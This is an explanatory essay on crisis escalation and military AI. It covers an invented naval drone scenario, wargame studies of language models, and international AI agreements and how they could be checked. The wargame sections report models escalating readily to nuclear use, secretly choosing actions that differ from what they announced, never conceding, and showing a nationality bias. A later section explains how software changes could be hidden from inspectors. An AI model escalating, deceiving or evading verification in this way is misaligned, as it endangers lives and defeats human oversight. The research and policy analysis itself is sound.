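In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, and marked six major thresholds along it. On this view, leaders can choose a rung, stop there and bargain. A side that would win at the next rung up has "escalation dominance" and can press its rival to back down.

Schelling was less confident that escalation could be controlled. He used the phrase "threat that leaves something to chance" for a threat to raise the risk of a war neither side wants. Suppose two navies face each other over an island worth 10 units to each side, and each day of the standoff carries a 0.5% chance of a war in which each would lose 1,000. Each side's expected loss from staying one more day is 5, so staying makes sense only if a side thinks its rival has a better than 50% chance of leaving that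 day. If the standoff lasts 30 days, the total chance of war is about 14%.

Leaders can use such a threat sensibly only if they have some idea of the daily risk. If badly matched drone software raised it to 5%, each side's expected loss from staying one more day would be 50, five times the value of the island. Both should leave at once, but they might not know that the risk had risen.

A firebreak is a line between levels of violence that both sides can see and have reason not to cross. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is the best example, because even a small nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The use of AI cannot serve as a firebreak in the same way, because it leaves no visible sign. The line between destroying machines and killing people is more promising. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike,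 saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But if states come to regard drones as acceptable targets, they will probably shoot at them more often, and each exchange could hit a crewed ship by mistake.

Critics object that Cold War escalation ladders assumed more control than leaders had. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The destroyers were following a signalling procedure that Washington had sent to Moscow, but the submarine's crew apparently never received it. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him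 out of it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev chose any of these steps. Escalation ladders are still useful for identifying places to stop, but they don't describe well how a crisis unfolds.

### Five minutes at sea

Suppose a Red frigate and a Blue frigate are patrolling 30 kilometres apart near a disputed island. Red has armed drone boats, Blue has armed aerial drones, and each side's lawyers and testers have approved the rules its machines follow.

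| Time | Event | Rule behind it | How the other side could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A Red drone boat swerves around a fishing boat and speeds towards the Blue frigate | Avoid collisions | The start of an attack |
| 0:20 | Two Blue drones already in the air move in to follow the boat | Shadow any fast boat heading for the frigate | Armed drones closing on a Red vessel |
| 1:20 | Red jams the drones' radio links | Jam armed drones within two kilometres of a Red vessel | Preparation for an attack |
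| 1:30 | The Blue drones head for their base ashore, which takes them towards the Red frigate | If the link fails, go home by the shortest route | An attack on the frigate |
| 2:30 | The Red frigate's defensive gun destroys both drones | Fire at armed drones approaching within two kilometres | The first shots of a war |
| 2:40 | The Blue frigate launches missiles at the gun's radar | Return fire at the source of any attack | An attempt to sink the frigate |
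| 2:50 | The Red frigate launches missiles at the Blue frigate | Return fire at any ship that launches missiles | The same |
| 3:00 | Red software jams a Blue coastal radar that also watches for nuclear missiles | Blind any sensor guiding missiles to the frigate | Preparation for a nuclear strike |
| 4:40 | A Blue missile gets through and kills Red sailors | None | Grounds for war |

This is mostly inadvertent escalation, because no machine malfunctioned and nobody broke a rule. An inquiry in either country would clear its own navy. Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own software, because the outcome depends on both navies' rules and each keeps its rules secret. AI Frontiers expects that rival military AIs will probably first meet in a real confrontation, since no country will reveal its true capabilities beforehand.

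The scenario leaves out officers who might notice what was happening. It also depends on one careless rule, the direct route home, which is easy to fix once somebody spots it. But a sensible officer might write any of the other rules, and Directive 3000.09 exempts this kind of gun from senior review.

### What a pause would cost

An officer could step in before Red jams the drones, at 1:20. Red would lose little by waiting another minute, but officers would have to make this decision for every close approach, perhaps dozens of times a day.

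A pause before the gun fires is much more dangerous. Drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour cover the last two kilometres in 40 seconds. If an officer spends 20 of those seconds checking whether the drones have just lost their links, the gun has only one kilometre left in which to stop them, and if the attack is real, the delay could kill the crew.

The best time to pause is at 2:40, before Blue returns fire. Blue has lost two machines and no people, and its defensive guns can stay on while officers call the other ship. Suppose Blue waits five minutes, the attack is real, and Red fires one missile a minute. If Blue's defences stop each missile 90% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41%. With a one-minute pause, it is 10%.

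Blue can compare these risks with the risk of firing by mistake. Five missiles would produce half a hit on average, so if a hit kills 40 sailors, pausing during a real attack would lead to 20 deaths on average. If the attack is not real, and returning fire has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people, firing would lead to 1,000 deaths on average. Even if immediate fire would have stopped all five missiles, Blue should wait unless it is more than 98% sure that the attack is real. If mistaken fire led to war only 1 time in 100, Blue would still have to be more than 83% sure.

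These numbers are invented, and they assume that five minutes is long enough to discover the mistake, but they show why a captain may choose differently from a government. The sailors at risk during the pause are the captain's own crew, while most of the people who would die in the war are elsewhere. The captain's superiors in the navy should therefore set the length of the pause beforehand.

A short pause at sea can also keep national leaders from rushing a decision. AI Frontiers notes that people under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that in 1962 many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days and were dropped after further discussion. In the scenario, Blue's leaders would lose a warning radar just when they might have only minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack was under way.

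### Four experiments with language models

Drones at sea follow fixed rules, but a language model asked for advice in the same crisis could recommend almost anything. Researchers have tested which actions models select in simulated crises. Two early studies are *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The main recent ones are *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

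| Study | Models | Size | Actions to choose from | Main result | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4-Base | 150 simulations | 27 | Nuclear actions were 0 to 0.21% of the total for four models, about 7% for GPT-4-Base | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per set-up | 21, none nuclear | Models matched experts on 9 to 16 actions | 214 experts in 48 teams |
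| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers | 5 in crisis questions | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of crisis answers | None |

Rivera and colleagues had one model control all eight simulated countries for 14 days. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That model had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

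Users can change this behaviour easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, and the average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if a few added words can have this much effect, a different prompt could also make the model more aggressive. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, so its results don't show whether the model's advice was prudent or amounted to giving in.

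### How the models compared with experts

Only Lamparth and colleagues tested people on the same crisis, which resembles the one between the two frigates. An American aircraft carrier faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first advise the president on rules for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams recommend what to do next.

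GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human behaviour. All three were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

Even among human teams that began with de-escalation, 65% chose aggressive action after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. Humans and models differed more in how they reached a decision. The experts argued with one another, while the simulated team members nearly always agreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices. A commander who asked a model to imitate a debate among advisers would therefore have heard little disagreement.

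Some teams of experts read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no significant effect on the rules they recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. The result is still worrying because it suggests that telling senior officials a weapon's failure rate may not be enough to make them use it more carefully.

### Payne's nuclear crises

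In Payne's games, two models lead rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces an intention and then secretly chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. The 30 actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the theatre of war. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike on cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models described first nuclear use as a distinct threshold but crossed it readily, and they treated all-out war as the threshold that mattered. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one.

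GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline. Even so, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious.

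These figures made alarming headlines, as *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out, but the rules of the game favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not count in the score. A threat against cities moved the border much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Two of the three all-out wars happened in that scenario.

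Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three rungs higher. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, cites this rule as a reason to look more closely at the headlines. A realistic simulation should include accidents, but these were very frequent. Even at 5%, a side that took ten such actions would have a 40% chance of at least one.

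### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

CSIS and the data company Scale AI released NDM Bench in early December 2026. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Of the benchmark's 151 scenarios, 76 concern a crisis and require the model to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times, with the options in random order.

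Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, reaching 22% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58%, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. A model's average level of escalation therefore doesn't show how often it recommends nuclear use, which is the behaviour that matters most.

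Both recent studies tested GPT-5.2, which used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the gap between the studies arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than individual decisions. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in 26% of 15-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent under rules that rewarded force, while models in the benchmark make a single recommendation.

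The models' advice was also unstable. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some tries but not on others. The multiple-choice format is not the only cause. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had five models answer in their own words and found that their answers differed far more than rephrasing could explain.

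### What this means for advice to commanders

These experiments show that an officer who asks a model once learns little about what it would usually recommend, and that a small change in the question can change the advice. The eight models in the benchmark together chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because nuclear states have different doctrines.

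An informal test suggests that newer models can be just as sensitive. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, a model of the same generation, did not show this pattern. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next version, or even about another model from the same company.

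The experiments cannot show how often a real military system would recommend escalation, because that depends on the system's instructions, documents and version, which armed forces do not publish. They also don't show why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the training text is skewed towards escalation because scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they de-escalate. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports a separate wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, argues that nobody yet knows the cause.

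None of these studies measured whether a person would follow the advice. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgment, so such studies test a situation that will not arise. This is persuasive about presidents, but in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". A president may never see the model's answer, only the options that a staff officer wrote with its help. The false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding in much the same way.

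Armed forces might still want to use such simulations to plan for war. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One danger is that a model may decide both what a player attempts and the result, so the game treats its errors as fact. Matlin would instead use open-ended wargames to find flaws in AI advisers. This is a better use because a single game can reveal a dangerous flaw, while even thousands cannot show that a plan would work against a real enemy.

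### Rules that a doctrine could contain

Four rules would have interrupted the crisis between the frigates, and an opponent could exploit each of them.

| Rule | Effect in the scenario | How an opponent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may shoot down incoming weapons but may not fire at whatever launched them | Blue's missiles stay on board at 2:40 | Keep firing until an officer approves a reply |
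| Drones must stay a set distance from foreign crewed ships | The Blue drones go home around the Red frigate | Move ships forward to push the drones out |
| After the first loss, automated attacks stop for five minutes | Officers have time to talk | Sacrifice a cheap drone to start the pause, then attack |
| No automated attack on systems that may serve nuclear forces | Red leaves the coastal radar alone | Use those systems to guide conventional weapons |

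The limit on return fire is the most valuable of the four, because it applies just before people start to die. It also puts the ship at fairly little disadvantage, since the ship can still defend itself and the captain can approve return fire in seconds once satisfied that the attack is real. The rule should specify who can give that approval if the captain is dead or out of contact.

A pause needs tighter conditions. It should never switch off defences, should end at once if a crewed ship is hit, and should apply only once in a given period. An opponent who sacrificed a drone would then gain at most five minutes, and a second attack would be good evidence that the first was deliberate. Distance rules are easier to abuse, because an opponent can take control of a little more sea each week without firing. A navy could reduce that risk by letting a named officer suspend the rule in a particular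 area.

The rule separating conventional AI from nuclear systems is the hardest to write. Many sensors and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and Red may not know what the coastal radar does, so its rule would have to require human approval for an attack on any large radar or military satellite. A country will not fully separate the two within its own forces either. Scharre and Depp mention AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks as one area where American work has continued. A doctrine could let such software block an intruder but require a person to approve cutting any link that carries warnings or orders.

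AI advice needs its own rule. Staff could put each question to the model several times, reordering the options, and show the commander how the answers varied. The options should always include a concession. Testers should use the same model version and instructions as the staff, and test both with and without a deadline. Fujimoto and Benz warn that no method can yet verify whether a model will recommend catastrophic escalation. By the rule of three, to show that a model recommends unjustified nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crises, testers would need to run about 3,000 different crises without a failure. The benchmark has 76, and repeating them doesn't add different crises. An opponent could also run the same crises on a copy of a public model to predict its advice, which is another reason not to let one model's answer settle a decision.

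An opponent who wants to fight can exploit restraint, but automatic retaliation can be exploited too. If Red wanted to look like the victim, it could fly a damaged drone at Blue's ships, let Blue's machines fire the first missile and publish the video. Blue can make the limits on its machines harder to exploit by announcing that they exist but keeping the exact distances and times secret. Red would then know that a silence after the first shots might be a pause, and that it had a few minutes to use the hotline.

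## Promises between rivals and how to check them

Any safety doctrine is partly a message to other states. A lock on a firing circuit prevents accidents even if other states don't know about it, but a limit on automatic return fire works much better if rival officers expect it. Foreign governments will also draw unintended conclusions from a published doctrine, as Chinese analysts did when the United States rescinded its list of forbidden AI uses.

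Promises between rivals come in three forms. A unilateral declaration is a statement that a state can make and withdraw on its own. A confidence-building measure is a step short of a treaty, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding. A verified treaty sets limits and gives each side a way to check that the other is complying.

### Nuclear promises, from pledges to inspections

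The best-known unilateral declaration on nuclear weapons is the no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use them unless another state does first. China made one in October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. India's version is weaker because it allows a nuclear reply to a biological or chemical attack. American presidents have considered and rejected the idea, mainly because allies who fear a conventional invasion want the United States to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

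A no-first-use pledge gives inspectors nothing physical to check. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but East German military documents that became public after 1990 showed that Warsaw Pact exercises had still assumed early nuclear use. Russia withdrew the pledge in 1993. Foreign analysts have found China's pledge more credible, partly because they believed that China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Preparing a surprise attack would then have taken time, and satellites might have seen the preparations. That reassurance weakens as China builds forces that can launch quickly.

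The 1963 hotline was a confidence-building measure. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, so the two governments set up a direct teletype link. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, which they said they had mistaken for an Egyptian one. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. A hotline works only if both sides are willing to use it, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

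The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed one another and sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at passing ships. It did not limit weapons or set fixed distances. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents, with little publicity. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement needed no inspectors because the other navy's sailors could see any breach.

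New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To verify this, each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the crew opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If 40 of a country's 400 missiles secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one, and three years of checks would have about a 96% chance.

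Even this system depended on both governments wanting it. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What states have promised about military AI

The main international promises on military AI so far are all declarations, made by states individually or jointly. None is legally binding or lets one state check whether another is keeping its promise.

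| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it commits a state to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | China, Russia | Keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia | Use military AI responsibly and keep talking |
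| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | China, Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, a way to switch systems off |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China | Similar safeguards, plus the nuclear promise of 2022 |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Only these two took part | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
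| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | United States, China | Clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing |

The nuclear promise that the United States, Britain and France issued for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. The one Presidents Biden and Xi made when they met in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision itself and, like the Senate's proposed ban, leaves out warnings and advice. The American and Chinese governments each published their own account of the Lima meeting.

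The wording hides other disagreements. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds broad agreement that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions that covers. It adds that in China the term "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly means the software used in technical systems. The American term also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about these systems and both keep their word, yet each believe the other was cheating.

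American officials drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Their first version, in February 2023, included the 2022 sentence on nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out. Most of what remained resembled rules the Pentagon already had, so the United States gave up very little by endorsing the declaration. A smaller country with no testing rules would have had to do substantial work to comply.

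The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the strongest military powers has fallen with each summit. China endorsed the first text but not the second, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the third. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while rivals do not.

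### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on weapons do not bind states either, but the votes show who objects. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. China, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour, but by November 2025 it had joined Russia in opposing such resolutions. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, gives that year's committee vote as 156 to 5. The resolution asked negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly passed it by 164 to 6, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Stop Killer Robots'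 *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support in October 2026.

The United States also changed its vote on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes a resolution that mainly urged states to study the subject and authorised a three-day meeting about it. More than 160 states supported it in committee. The United States, which had voted for a similar text in 2024, voted no, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The administration was opposing where it thought the talks would lead. American diplomats said the resolution risked starting down the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime".

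A second resolution, led by Mexico, dealt with AI in nuclear command. Its text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The committee approved it by 115 to 8, but 44 states abstained, far more than on the other two resolutions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had promised much the same thing in 2022, so its vote suggests that a government may reject a limit other states demand even when it has accepted a similar one it wrote itself.

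Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend the three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026 and that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. The proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Delegates agreed that more talks would be useful, but agreed on little else.

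### The weapons talks in Geneva

The most detailed negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted it in September 2026.

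The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies to it, and requires human judgment and control. Many states had wanted a stronger text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack its target. Without it, investigators would struggle to establish whether a person had exercised the judgment the text requires.

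Several delegations set out their positions a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia repeated its opposition to new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Austria replied that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches". Britain and China avoided that argument and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

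By then 76 states, 70 of them voting members of the convention, wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The Red Cross agreed that the experts' draft was enough to begin negotiations (ICRC). In August, its president and the UN secretary-general had called for binding rules "with even greater urgency" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

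The consensus rule favored the opponents. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. The November conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as some states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty has more than 160 members and made the weapon disreputable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the militaries whose machines are most likely to meet in a crisis.

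### A change that nobody can see

Suppose a coastal missile battery fires only when an officer approves the target, which puts the officer "in the loop". A software update then lets the battery fire by itself unless the officer objects within ten seconds, which puts the officer "on the loop". The launchers, crew and building stay the same, so a satellite picture taken the next day shows no difference, and only the battery's owner knows about the change.

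Visiting the battery would not help much, because its software can be restored to the approved version in minutes. Under New START, a host country could not easily remove extra warheads between learning which base the inspectors had chosen and letting them in. Random inspections will never catch a country that can undo every violation before the inspectors arrive, however many bases they visit.

Inspecting the software itself would raise two more problems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are not yet good enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. The owner would also have a strong reason to refuse inspection, because anyone who can study a targeting program closely may learn how to fool it. In warhead counts, by contrast, covers could hide the weapon's design from inspectors.

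### What five remedies could detect

Analysts and diplomats have proposed several ways to make promises about AI easier to believe. They differ in what they could reveal.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of procedures | Rules on the two sides that would clash | A false description |
| Incident notification | Whether a strange act was an accident | An incident that the other side did not see and the owner hides |
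| Joint exercises | How machines behave at a distance, and reactions too fast for a person | Different software in wartime |
| Test evidence | Poor reliability in the conditions tested | A different version in service |
| Hardware monitoring | Large training projects, or a tampered switch | Whether the person at the switch had time to think |

The first two measures are mainly for rivals who want to avoid war and fear a mistake. If the two navies off the disputed island had exchanged their rules for drones that lose contact, someone might have noticed that Blue's drones would fly straight at Red's frigate on their way home. Each side could describe such a rule without revealing how its software recognises targets. A 1971 agreement set a nuclear precedent for notification by requiring Washington and Moscow to warn each other of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear incident that could lead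 to war. In 2021 the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. A government could lie in a notification, but the other side's radar would often have recorded the same event.

Response times in military exercises offer a limited test of whether a person approves each shot. A person needs at least a second or two to read a screen and approve a target, and usually much longer. If a ship responds to an unexpected mock attack in a tenth of a second, no one approved that particular shot. A slow response doesn't prove that someone did, because software can be programmed to wait. Observers could therefore catch a state that broke its promise of human approval and hid this carelessly, but they could never confirm that a state was keeping its promise.

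Test evidence would be stronger if the rival, or a neutral laboratory, chose some of the test cases and kept them secret until testing began. The owner could publish the software's fingerprint, so that inspectors could later check whether the copy in a weapon matched it. That check would cover only the weapons they examined, on the day they examined them.

The same technique could protect records. Each night a navy could publish a fingerprint of that day's logs. After a disputed attack, it could show an investigator the logs for the relevant hour, and the investigator could confirm that nobody had changed them since that night. A log that was incomplete or false from the start would still pass this check, so the weapon would need a recorder that its crew could not switch off. But the method would give an honest state a way to prove its account, and the logs would stay secret until the state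 chose to show them.

One form of hardware monitoring, counting advanced chips and watching data centres, could reveal a large effort to train a new model, but not what a finished model does inside a weapon. Another is to put a physical switch in the weapon's firing circuit that can only be closed by hand, and seal it so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened the casing. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras to learn what happened between their visits. With a sealed switch, rivals could make promises about a weapon's wiring instead of its software. A state could hide a software change by reloading the old program before a visit, but that would not repair a broken seal.

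This could work for a few hundred large launchers in known places, but not for a million small drones. Nuclear states would also be reluctant to let foreigners near their launch circuits. Even on a large launcher, the seal would show only that someone had pressed a switch, and that person might have been approving whatever the screen recommended.

### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

Supporters of such promises see them as a start. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see it less favorably. The Dutch chairman of the expert group told delegates that much of the value lay in the understanding they had built over three years. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, since governments are still working out what they want from it. They point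 to confidence-building measures, which were used alongside formal limits in the Cold War.

A promise can also restrain a government from within. An officer who thinks an automated system goes too far can cite the promise, and an official who wants to break it has to worry about leaks. Both effects are weaker in a closed state than in one with a free press and an inquisitive legislature. A promise may therefore restrain a democracy more than a closed rival, which is a fair reason for democracies to be careful about what they sign.

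Critics think that declarations let governments look busy. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told the Associated Press that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority won't mean much until agreements turn it into operational safeguards. A more serious criticism is that agreements can give states a false sense of security. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme. A state that neglected its defences because it trusted that signature would have been worse off than with no treaty.

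The harm a broken promise does depends on what the other side gave up because of it. If relying on a rival's promise brings a country 1 unit of benefit when the rival complies and 20 units of harm when it doesn't, the country should rely on the promise only if it is more than 95% sure the rival will comply. Without inspections, it will seldom be that sure. If China promised not to use AI to hunt for missile submarines, the United States would be foolish to spend less on hiding its own.

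The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is different because no rival has to weaken its defenses in return. It also suits the governments that make it, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation shows that some leaders may see an advantage in giving up control, so the promise rules out something a government might otherwise do. If Russia made it too, other states would lose nothing by welcoming it, as long as they kept their own warning systems and second-strike forces unchanged.

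This favours starting with limits that a rival can observe. If a navy promises to keep its armed drones a kilometre away from foreign crewed ships, the crews of those ships can see each violation, as crews could under the 1972 agreement. A rival cannot see whether an officer approves every target, so it would need sealed recorders or something like them before it could safely rely on that promise.
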